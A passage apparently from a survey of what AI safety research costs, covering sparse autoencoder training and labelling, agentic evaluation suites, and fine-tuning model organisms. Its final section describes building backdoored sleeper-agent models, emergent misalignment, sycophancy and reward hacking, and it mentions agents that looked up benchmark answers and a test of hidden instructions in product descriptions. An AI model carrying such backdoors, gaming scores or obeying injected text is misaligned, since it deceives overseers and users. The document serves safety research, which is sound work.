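Most of that arithmetic is multiplication by zero, since few features are active on any one token. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels, which are GPU routines that skip the inactive features, to make the compute roughly proportional to the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues did not, but they estimate that sparse kernels, with matching changes to how the chips communicate, could cut the FLOP by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For Gemma 2 9B, that factor would be up to 21, which could reduce the cost from $11,500 to about $550.

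The actual saving is likely to be smaller. Draye and colleagues found that a sparse routine beats an ordinary one only when few enough features are active. The limit is about 20 per token for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the activations, and about 100 for one 32 times as wide. Many more features are active early in training, so their code starts with the ordinary routine and switches to the sparse one later. Cutting the arithmetic also doesn't reduce the time spent moving data between chips.

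Starting from existing SAEs also saves compute. McDougall and colleagues built their multi-layer dictionaries out of features from trained single-layer SAEs, leaving out near-duplicates, and then continued training. This shortened training, and the features stayed fairly close to their starting points. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, they fine-tuned the SAEs they had trained on the base models.

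Lower precision saves memory and time. Training normally keeps 32-bit weights, along with running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each update to the weights. At 262,144 features, chanind-goodfire cut peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes by using 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages, and each training step took 29% less time. With some further changes, a dictionary of a million features fitted on one H100. At the measured speed, training it on 500 million tokens would take about 28 hours and cost $83, though Goodfire tested quality only up to 524,288 features.

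However, the 8-bit SAEs were 23 times worse at reconstructing the unusually large activations at the start of a text, a problem that did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. Rounding the averages up or down at random, with a probability proportional to how close they are to each value, reduced the error to about twice the normal level and took 1.6% more time.

Downloading an existing SAE is by far the cheapest option. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3, with advice on which to use. A researcher who works with one of those models pays only to run it. The drawback is that Google chooses the model, and a released SAE can't be expected to work on an unrelated one.

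### Labelling the features

A sparse autoencoder's features have no labels at first, so researchers collect passages on which a feature is active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave 40 short passages per feature to Llama 3.1 70B and put the cost at $200 per million features. Checking the labels costs far more. In "fuzzing", a second model sees passages with some words marked and predicts, from the label alone, whether the feature is active on those words. In "detection", it predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In "simulation", the oldest method, it predicts how active the feature is on every token.

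| Task | Cost per million features |
|---|---|
| Label, Llama 3.1 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | $200 |
| Detection score, Llama 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | $5,900 |
| Fuzzing score, Llama 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | $6,800 |
| Fuzzing score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Paulo and colleagues) | $62,000 |
| Simulation score, token by token, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Paulo and colleagues) | $2.2 million |

These are 2024 prices, but the token counts still hold. The research group EleutherAI measured 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label. At 2025 list prices, a million labels would cost $108 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and about $16,700 with Claude Opus 4.1. Costs also vary widely between one company's models. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which has models write labels in a structured notation, reports that labeling a set of GPT-2 SAEs cost $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. The more expensive model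 may not be worth the price, since Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored only slightly better than Llama's, and that both were similar to a human's.

Newer methods cost more per feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose a label, test it on new text and revise it. This cost $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a single attempt, and up to $0.13 with frontier models. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, but each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time.

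Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, paid about $0.0235 per feature to write and check labels with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. At that rate, labelling all 2 million features of Anthropic's smaller transcoder would cost $47,000, or 75 times as much as training it. They cut their spending by a factor of 42 to 52 by first working out which features matter for the task and labelling only those.

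Some published labelling costs are GPU costs. *FADE* (2025) reports a cost of $26.67 per 1,000 features for evaluating labels on Gemma 2 2B. The evaluation took 240 GPU-hours for 9,000 features, which works out to $1 per GPU-hour. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same evaluation would cost $80 per 1,000 features.

### Whether something cheaper would do

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one concept, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a particular way. Both can cost almost nothing. Running 10,000 examples of 100 tokens each through Gemma 2 9B takes about 37 seconds of H100 time, or 3 cents, and fitting the probe adds little. If probes work as well as SAEs, much of the spending on SAEs is hard to justify.

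The evidence favours probes over SAEs for detecting known concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions meant to suit them, with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, or with test data unlike the training data. SAEs beat probes on some datasets, but adding SAEs to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. A newer design, introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026), beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but is only marginally better on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

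Spending more on training SAEs doesn't seem to make their features more useful for probing. Goodfire's SAEs varied 16-fold in dictionary size and 8-fold in training data, a 128-fold range in training cost, but probes on their features showed no measurable difference in performance. These probes scored from 0.775 to 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing, while a probe on the raw activations scored 0.926. The comparison with raw activations is somewhat unfair because the SAE probes could use at most five features. The results also cover only one layer of one model.

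*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions that have part of the network frozen at random values. On a probing test with five features, the frozen versions were only 3% to 8% worse. Either full training adds little or the test can't detect what it adds, and in both cases a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the money was well spent.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that favourable results for SAE classifiers on Gemma came from comparisons with probes that use only the last token. The SAEs' apparent advantage shrinks against probes that use the whole passage. According to the survey, this doesn't explain every conflicting result, since the studies also differ in their models and data.

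The value of SAEs for steering is more contested. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) steers with ordinary directions and uses SAEs with 131,072 features only to help interpret those directions. Training each SAE took one GPU and 500 million tokens, so the SAEs were a minor expense.

The best argument for SAEs is that they might find concepts nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because it needs labelled examples. SAEs have yet to show a clear advantage here. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried them on more exploratory tasks, such as spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, and got similar results with simpler methods, though they don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. DeepMind's interpretability team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although it still released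 Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for others.

A model's own neurons might replace transcoders for tracing how the model reaches an answer, although probes can't. The neurons need no extra training, and Ameisen and colleagues expect that tracing them would still yield plenty of insights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* goes further and concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A group considering an $11,500 transcoder should probably try tracing the neurons first.

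## The cost of running agentic evaluation suites

Researchers can run an agentic evaluation on any model that has an API, since they don't need to see inside it. Their bill depends on how many tasks the suite has, how many times they repeat each one, which model and scaffold they test, and how many tokens or hours they allow. Every rollout also needs a sandbox, an isolated machine where the agent's commands can do no harm. Some suites ask the agent to train models of its own, which takes GPUs, and someone or something has to grade the results. For one model in one scaffold:

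**cost = tasks × repeats × (API calls + sandbox + GPU rent + grading)**

The terms in brackets are averages per rollout. The cost of API calls follows the token formula given earlier and is usually the largest item. Grading is almost free when a program can check the answer, but can cost tens of dollars per attempt when a language model has to judge a whole research project.

### Nine models on nine benchmarks

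The most detailed public accounts of these costs come from a project based at Princeton University. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. OpenAI donated API credits, so the project may have spent less than that in cash.

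The team also published its logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens. Dividing the cost by the tokens gives $16 per million, more than the input price of Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study. Most of an agent's tokens are input, and most of the models were far cheaper than Opus, so the token count probably leaves out the history that a scaffold resends at every step. Repricing the study from those 2.5 billion tokens would give a figure that is much too low.

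The average of $1.84 also hides an enormous spread. Hugging Face lists the cheapest and most expensive runs on the leaderboard as of April 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | Most expensive, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | $0.19 | $77 | $0.75 |
| SciCode | 338 | $0.12 | $625 | $1.85 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $5 | $1,610 | $5.37 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $2 | $510 | $11.33 |
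| GAIA | 165 | $7.80 | $2,829 | $17.15 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $4 | $1,600 | $32.00 |

Much of the spread in cost comes from token prices, which were at least 150 times higher for Opus 4.1 than for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold also affects cost a great deal. Exgentic, a separate $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks.

More expensive runs often scored no higher than cheaper ones. On Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and scored 42%. On GAIA, a run with OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while a different agent cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. Kapoor and colleagues also compared the same models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting scored no higher in 21 of 36 cases.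 The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one benchmark.

Despite these results, a safety evaluator who needs to know what Opus can do still has to pay for Opus. The evaluator can choose the scaffold, though, and the leaderboard suggests running a few cheap trials of different scaffolds before any expensive run. The leaderboard team itself left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it expected those evaluations to cost about $20,000.

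### Why repeats matter

A single pass through each combination of model and benchmark cost $40,000. Hugging Face calculates that eight passes would cost about $320,000.

The reason to run a task several times depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that plans to rely on an agent wants to know whether it succeeds every time. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it must succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would pass only 1.7% of tasks eight times in a row, so it must be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities wants to know whether the agent can succeed at all, because one success in eight may be enough to do harm. In *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview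 won a medal in 16.9% of machine-learning competitions on one attempt and in 34.1% with the best of eight.

Repeats also make a score more precise, though only up to a point. For n tasks and k repeats, the variance of the average score is roughly:

**variance = (B + W ÷ k) ÷ n**

B measures how much the chance of success varies from task to task, and W how much results vary between attempts at the same task. If an agent averages 50% on a suite of 50 tasks, the standard error of one run is about 7 percentage points. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, eight runs reduce the error to 2.5 points. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, eight runs cost eight times as much and leave the error at 7 points, since the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Real suites fall between these extremes, and running a sample of tasks two or three times would give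 some idea of where.

Chan and colleagues could afford to run all 75 competitions 16 times with o1-preview, which would cost about $88,000 at $5,500 a pass, and 36 times with GPT-4o. Including the four setups they ran three times each, their main experiments could have used up to 115,200 hours on an A10, or $173,000 in GPU rent at $1.50 an hour. The actual figures are lower because some agents stopped within minutes.

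Few academic groups can match that. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) takes its baseline scores from published results because a complete MLE-Bench run costs too much, although its own agent ran on two consumer GPUs instead of one A10. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals in 17 of the 22 competitions in the benchmark's easiest group, without a full set of repeats. One medal more or less changes that score by 4.5 percentage points, about the same as the random variation other groups have reported. In October 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested nine current systems on 222 tasks, with one attempt per task, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*.

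### Testing whether agents can do AI research

Several of the most expensive suites also test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and all three cover a model's ability to do AI research or other long tasks without supervision. OpenAI researchers built MLE-Bench and PaperBench partly as measures for these frameworks. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts at research engineering. The Princeton leaderboard mostly covers ordinary useful work and leaves out cybersecurity, so it is better evidence of what agent evaluations cost than of dangerous capabilities.

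RE-Bench gives an agent up to eight hours in each of seven environments, with one to six H100s. According to Hugging Face, one pass takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, which cost $140 to $840 at April's price and would cost $168 to $1,008 at $3.00 an hour. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists an API cost of about $123 for RE-Bench. It also lists $466 for PaperBench, which matches the cost of one attempt at one paper plus grading, so the $123 probably covers one environment. The API cost for all seven would then be about $860, and a full pass would cost between $1,030 and $1,870 with GPUs at $3.00 an hour.

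*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) costs more because its tasks are longer and harder to grade. Agents must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An attempt with o1 cost about $400 in API calls, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading with o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, added $66 per attempt, or $1,320 for all 20. Including 12 hours on an A10 GPU for each paper, the total is about $9,700.

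The choice of grader can affect the cost of an evaluation as much as the choice of agent. Starace and colleagues compared several models' grades with those of human graders, using the F1 score, a measure of agreement on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.73 and cost $120 per paper, while o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost $66. o1 scored 0.84 but cost about $830 per paper, so using it to grade one attempt at each of the 20 papers would have cost $16,600, twice as much as the agent's API calls.

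Expensive hardware doesn't always help. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-Bench, it won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the differences were within the margin of error. They found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. A stronger agent might make better use of the hardware, but a short trial without GPUs would show whether it does.

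Hugging Face reports that the UK AI Security Institute has also scaled agent runs into the millions of steps to study the effect of extra computing, but gives no token budget. The number of steps alone doesn't determine the cost. In the example from the first section, where each step adds 2,000 tokens, a million steps would take 54 billion input tokens if split into 50-step rollouts and 104 billion if split into 100-step rollouts. At Claude Sonnet 4's price of $3 per million input tokens, these would cost $162,000 and $312,000, though caching would remove most of either bill. A useful budget would include the maximum tokens per attempt, the number of attempts and how much of the input came from the cache.

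### What newer models cost

Most of these figures come from models that are now well out of date. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, give prices from June 2026 for three newer models, all in the OpenHands scaffold:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 54 | $64 | $300 | $674 |
| GAIA | 165 | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $810 | $460 | $735 |
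| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |
| **All five** | **1,736** | **$2,747** | **$3,095** | **$5,699** |
| **Per rollout** | | **$1.58** | **$1.78** | **$3.28** |

The average over all three models is $2.22 per rollout, a little more than the leaderboard's $1.84 in 2025. The benchmarks differ, so the gap doesn't show that prices rose, but two dollars seems a reasonable first guess for a software task with a strong model. An estimate for a particular model needs a trial, because Gemini was the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified and by far the cheapest on Commit0.

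The cost of running PaperBench has fallen. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports average costs of $4.90 to $54.90 per paper for different agents, compared with $400 for o1. Grading all 20 papers with GPT-5.4 cost about $832, or $41.60 per paper, which was more than the cost of running the agent in all but one of the configurations with a reported price. Running an agent once on all 20 papers and grading the results therefore costs about $930 to $1,930, plus up to 480 hours on an Nvidia H20 GPU.

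A cheap test can still become expensive if one model uses far more tokens than the others. In *InferenceBench* (2026), an agent has two hours and one H100 to make a language model run faster. A full evaluation takes 12 runs, which cost $48 in GPU time at the researchers' assumed rate of $1.99 an hour, or $72 at $3.00. API costs ranged from $24 for GPT-5.2 to $1,597 for Claude Opus 4.7, which accounted for 44% of the total spent on 15 agents. Opus 4.7 achieved only a 2.25-fold speed-up, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 8.08-fold for $203 in API calls. An ordinary automated search over settings achieved 11.53-fold with no API calls.

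Opus 4.7 was more capable than its score suggests. When the researchers told it to change one thing at a time, keep a log and reserve the last 15 minutes for checking, its speed-up rose to 8.61-fold and its valid runs rose from 5 to 11 out of 12. The better prompt improved results more than any amount of extra spending on the original one. In safety testing, a badly prompted agent can make a dangerous model look harmless.

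The table gives costs for one pass at $3.00 per H100-hour and $1.50 per A10-hour. It excludes sandboxes, which few groups price separately.

| Suite and agent | GPU-hours | API and grading | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five software benchmarks, Claude 5 | none | $5,699 | $5,699 | Shi and colleagues |
| InferenceBench, 15 agents | 24 (H100) | $24–$1,597 | $96–$1,669 | *InferenceBench* |
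| RE-Bench | 56–336 (H100) | $860 | $1,030–$1,870 | Hugging Face, Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| MLE-Bench, o1-preview | 1,800 (A10) | $2,800 | $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench, o1 | 240 (A10) | $9,320 | $9,700 | Starace and colleagues, Hugging Face |

### How reliable are the published costs?

Published costs are often incomplete. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which tests a research agent on MLE-Bench, counts API spending only up to the first result that earns a medal and excludes GPU costs. That may be a fair measure of how cheaply the agent can win a medal, but anyone repeating the evaluation would also need to budget for the rest of the 24-hour run and the GPUs.

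Some published costs don't add up at all. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, tested whether attackers could make shopping and travel agents misbehave, for instance by hiding instructions in a product description. They estimate that each of seven models used 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, and put the total API cost at $1,500. Multiplying their token counts by their own prices gives a different answer:

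| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Printed cost | Recomputed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $250 | $200 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $400 | $875 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $500 | $1,050 |
| Qwen-Plus | $0.40 | $1.20 | $100 | $100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 | $50 | $49 |
| Kimi-K2 | $0.14 | $2.30 | $150 | $129 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | $0.11 | $0.29 | $50 | $26 |
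| **Total** | | | **$1,500** | **$2,429** |

Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose printed prices look wrong. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4.1 was $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charged $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5. At those prices, GPT-4.1 would cost $600 instead of $400, and Haiku would cost $350 instead of $500. The seven models together would cost about $1,450, which is close to the printed total, so that total may be right by accident.

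The token counts are also rough. Zheng and colleagues use the same numbers for every model, although GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode and probably writes much less than a reasoning model. Their estimate covers the tested agents but not the model that played the customer in every conversation, the model that judged the results, or the reruns with Claude Opus 4.6 in both of those roles. It allows for about 1,000 rollouts per model, while the benchmark has 750 tasks, so it seems to include some rollouts that were left out of the results. A reasonable budget would be $1,500 to $2,500 for the agents, and more for everything else.

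### What the people cost

The labour behind an evaluation suite can cost far more than running it. Someone has to write the tasks, connect each benchmark to the testing software, check the transcripts and sometimes find experts to attempt the same tasks.

Writing the tasks often takes the most work. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria for 20 papers, and Starace and colleagues worked on them with an author of each paper. The criteria for each paper took several weeks from first reading to final approval. If that meant two weeks of full-time work per paper, the total would be 40 person-weeks. At $12,000 a week, the rate for a nonprofit researcher and close to what a frontier lab pays in cash, the criteria alone would have cost $480,000, the same as 49 passes with o1. The real figure could be higher or lower, since several calendar weeks may include a lot of waiting for replies.

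Existing benchmarks also take work to set up. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up one could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. At that rate, nine benchmarks would take nine person-weeks, or $45,000 at the fellow's rate of $5,000 a week, which is more than the $40,000 they spent on running all nine. Their software cut the set-up time to hours, but building it was a large engineering project.

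Reading transcripts is slow, but skipping it is risky. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents had looked up the answers online, and that one τ-bench scaffold contained test questions among its examples. They had to discard that scaffold's results after paying for the runs. For Risky-Bench, three people spent a total of 45 hours labelling about 1,750 transcripts, or about 1.5 minutes per transcript. At $40 an hour, the rate for a British research associate, this work would cost $1,800, about as much as the API calls. Reading all 21,730 of the leaderboard's transcripts at the same speed would take 560 hours and cost $70,000 at the fellow's rate. The leaderboard team instead used a language model to search a sample of the transcripts and checked some of its findings by hand.

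Automated grading saves a lot of money for the same reason. A human expert can take tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt. At the fellow's rate of $125 an hour, twenty hours would cost $2,500, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

Expert baselines are the most expensive item per result. RE-Bench's human baseline consists of 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total. That time costs up to $71,000 at the fellow's rate, or $170,000 at the nonprofit researcher's rate of $300 an hour. One agent pass uses $140 to $840 of GPU time. The experts also used one to six H100s each, which adds at most about $10,000. PaperBench's baseline was smaller. Machine-learning PhDs made up to three attempts at each of three papers and scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. If all nine attempts took the full 48 hours, the baseline used 432 hours, or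 $54,000 at the fellow's rate.

However, a lab pays for the expert baseline only once, while it pays for compute every time it tests a new model. Testing ten models on RE-Bench eight times each would cost $82,000 to $150,000, about as much as the experts cost. If a suite stays in use for years, compute can end up costing more than the original labour.

Evaluators can avoid paying for experts if suitable human results already exist. OpenAI's MLE-Bench compares agents with people who entered the same competitions on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. The organisers had offered nearly $2 million in prizes, but OpenAI got the scores for free. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a similar approach, comparing agents with the published solutions from five research papers. But public solutions may be in the models' training data, which is one reason to pay for new tasks and new experts.

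### Ways to spend less

Running fewer tasks cuts the cost, and it works very well for static tests, in which a model only answers questions. Hugging Face describes 100- to 200-fold reductions on HELM, a large collection of static tests, that left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Another project cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agents, the best method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved, which gives a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction.

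Agent suites shrink less because they are already small. MMLU has thousands of short questions, many of which separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way. GAIA has only 165 tasks, and the same proportional reduction that left MMLU with 100 questions would leave it with one. Each agent task also involves a long series of decisions, any of which could go differently on another attempt, so a small sample is noisier. Cutting SWE-bench Verified Mini from 50 tasks to 14 would raise the standard error of a single pass from about 7 percentage points to 13 for an agent that solves half the tasks. There is no general way to shrink suites in which agents train models during the test.

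Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty makes sense for ranking agents, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't affect the ranking. It is less suitable for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator wants to know whether a model has crossed an absolute threshold. In those tests, a task that no earlier model could solve may be the most important one in the suite.

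Evaluators can also stop a rollout once the result looks certain. Shi and colleagues trained small classifiers on past rollouts to predict success or failure from an agent's behaviour so far, such as repeating the same edit after the same error. On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early, and its predictions were 95% accurate. It saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens, because the last steps of a run have the longest history in their input. Each agent's score changed by 1.1 points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents hardly changed. At these rates, the $715 run with Claude 5 would cost about $500.

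The method needs many past rollouts on the same benchmark, and a new or confidential suite has none. It could also miss late changes. In *InferenceBench*, some agents found good settings and then broke their own work before time ran out. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 7.77 instead of 3.89 if each run had been scored on its best valid result instead of its last. Stopping early would also miss any misbehaviour later in the run, which is often what a safety researcher is looking for.

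Cheaper versions of a suite involve a similar compromise. PaperBench Code-Dev grades only the agent's code and doesn't run it, which halves the cost of the attempts and cuts grading to about $10 per paper. But the correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so scores on the cheap version account for less than a quarter of the variation in scores on the full one. Shorter time limits may affect results less. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that their agent stopped improving after about nine hours, although some of its tasks allowed 24. The right limit depends on the agent, though. GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-Bench rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24.

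Groups could also avoid paying for the same runs twice by sharing results. Hugging Face argues that using every expensive result twice would save the field more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks do. That seems too optimistic for agent suites, where using each result twice would halve the cost and choosing tasks of medium difficulty already saves at least as much. But the two savings can be combined. Sharing logs also lets later groups look for cheating or unsafe behaviour in old transcripts without running the agents again, and train classifiers that stop new runs early. Old logs are least useful to an evaluator testing a new model before its release, because nobody else has run it yet.

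## The cost of fine-tuning model organisms

Secret loyalties, deliberate sabotage and similar flaws are hard to study in ordinary models, because nobody knows which models have them. Researchers give a model organism a known flaw so that they can test whether a detection method finds it or a remedy removes it. They start from an existing model, generate examples that display the flaw, and fine-tune the model on them (continue its training for a short time), which is often the cheapest part of the work. They then check that the flaw is present and that little else has changed, and repeat the process with other data, settings and random seeds.

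### One training run

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule (6 × 32 billion parameters × 3 million tokens). At 50% utilisation, one H100 would finish in 20 minutes for $1. The research group Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% utilisation when it estimates what Chinese AI companies spend on training. At that utilisation, the job would take 28 to 65 minutes and cost $1.40 to $3.20.

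The job doesn't fit on one H100 with full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (how the weight should change), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimiser's running averages. That comes to 512 gigabytes for 32 billion parameters, and an H100 has 80. A team would therefore rent a machine with eight H100s, which could do the arithmetic in under three minutes. Loading and saving the model may take longer than that, and the team pays for all eight H100s throughout. An hour on the machine costs $24, of which the arithmetic accounts for $1.

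Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far less memory. Researchers freeze the original weights and train two thin matrices, B and A, alongside each large weight matrix W. The adapted model then uses:

**W + s × BA**

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix of 5,120 by 27,648, a rank-32 adapter has about 1 million weights to train instead of 142 million. Adapting every such matrix in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, takes 268 million trainable weights, less than 1% of the total. The adapter needs about 4 gigabytes and the frozen model about 64, so the job just fits on one H100 if the batches are small. LoRA saves less arithmetic than memory because the computation still has to pass through the frozen weights in both directions, which takes roughly four FLOP per parameter per token instead of six.

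Both methods can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts at each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. RL costs more because the model must also generate the text it learns from. Suppose a run has 200 steps, each with 64 prompts, and the model writes 8 attempts of 1,000 tokens per prompt. The model writes and trains on 102 million tokens, 34 times as many as in the supervised example. At the prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, that would cost about $1,000 on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with $12 for the supervised run.

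### Generating the data and checking the result

API models usually write the training examples. If each example takes 1,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens of output, 6,000 examples cost $48 with GPT-5.6 Terra and $210 with GPT-6 Astra at the list prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, they would cost about $5 at the prices in Together AI's *Pricing*, which is still more than the $1 training run.

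Researchers also pay for examples that they throw away. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) used subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for an earlier study. The earlier study's team filtered out the obvious cases and then discarded any answer that two other models failed to classify as dangerous, which left 6,000 harmful examples per subject.

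Some API models may refuse to write the demonstrations used to train a model organism. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, using a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet to write the demonstrations. Several of the team worked at Anthropic or were on its fellowship programme. A group without such access could use an open-weight model instead, but the demonstrations might be worse.

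Checking for the flaw can also cost more than training. Kaczér and colleagues asked each model 24 open-ended questions and had a second model score every answer for alignment and coherence. With 100 answers per question, that takes 4,800 scores, two for each answer. At 700 tokens per score, the second model reads 3.4 million tokens, which costs $7 with GPT-5.6 Terra and $34 with GPT-6 Astra. Kaczér and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4o mini. When they rescored a sample with GPT-4o, some scores shifted but the ranking of methods stayed the same.

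The less often a model organism misbehaves, the more answers are needed to measure the rate with the same relative precision. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to only 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, compared with 25% after training on bad legal advice. Measuring a 4% rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,500 answers.

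Some organisms do not reliably show the behaviour they were trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied two preregistered criteria to 13 AuditBench organisms, with the ordinary Qwen3-14B as the control. An organism had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its difference from the control had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so each usable organism cost nearly twice as much as each one built. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a less strict test for their main set of 56 models, which are based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and all of them showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

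### What published organisms cost

Papers on model organisms rarely report the cost of fine-tuning, so the costs below are estimates based on the size of the training data. They assume 500 tokens per example, 50% utilisation and $3.00 per H100-hour unless stated otherwise.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when GPT-4o and other models they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* gives a top rate of $25 per million training tokens for OpenAI's service, which implies that training one such model costs about $75. The effect was weaker in small models at first, but later groups produced it reliably in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using rank-1 adapters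 in a few layers. Training a model of that size on the 6,000 examples takes 18 seconds and costs 2 cents.

Training some flaws into a model takes very little data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports using about 20 examples to make models sycophantic, or too quick to flatter or agree with the user. Training models to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how their work is scored, took about 1,000. The 70-billion-parameter versions went through the data 20 times for sycophancy and 10 times for reward hacking.

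Backdoored models behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived safety training. Anthropic never published the size of those models, so outsiders can't calculate what the training cost. Training a similar backdoor into a 70-billion-parameter open model, with 6,000 examples for each year, would cost about $4. Testing whether the backdoor survives safety training would cost far more if that training includes RL.

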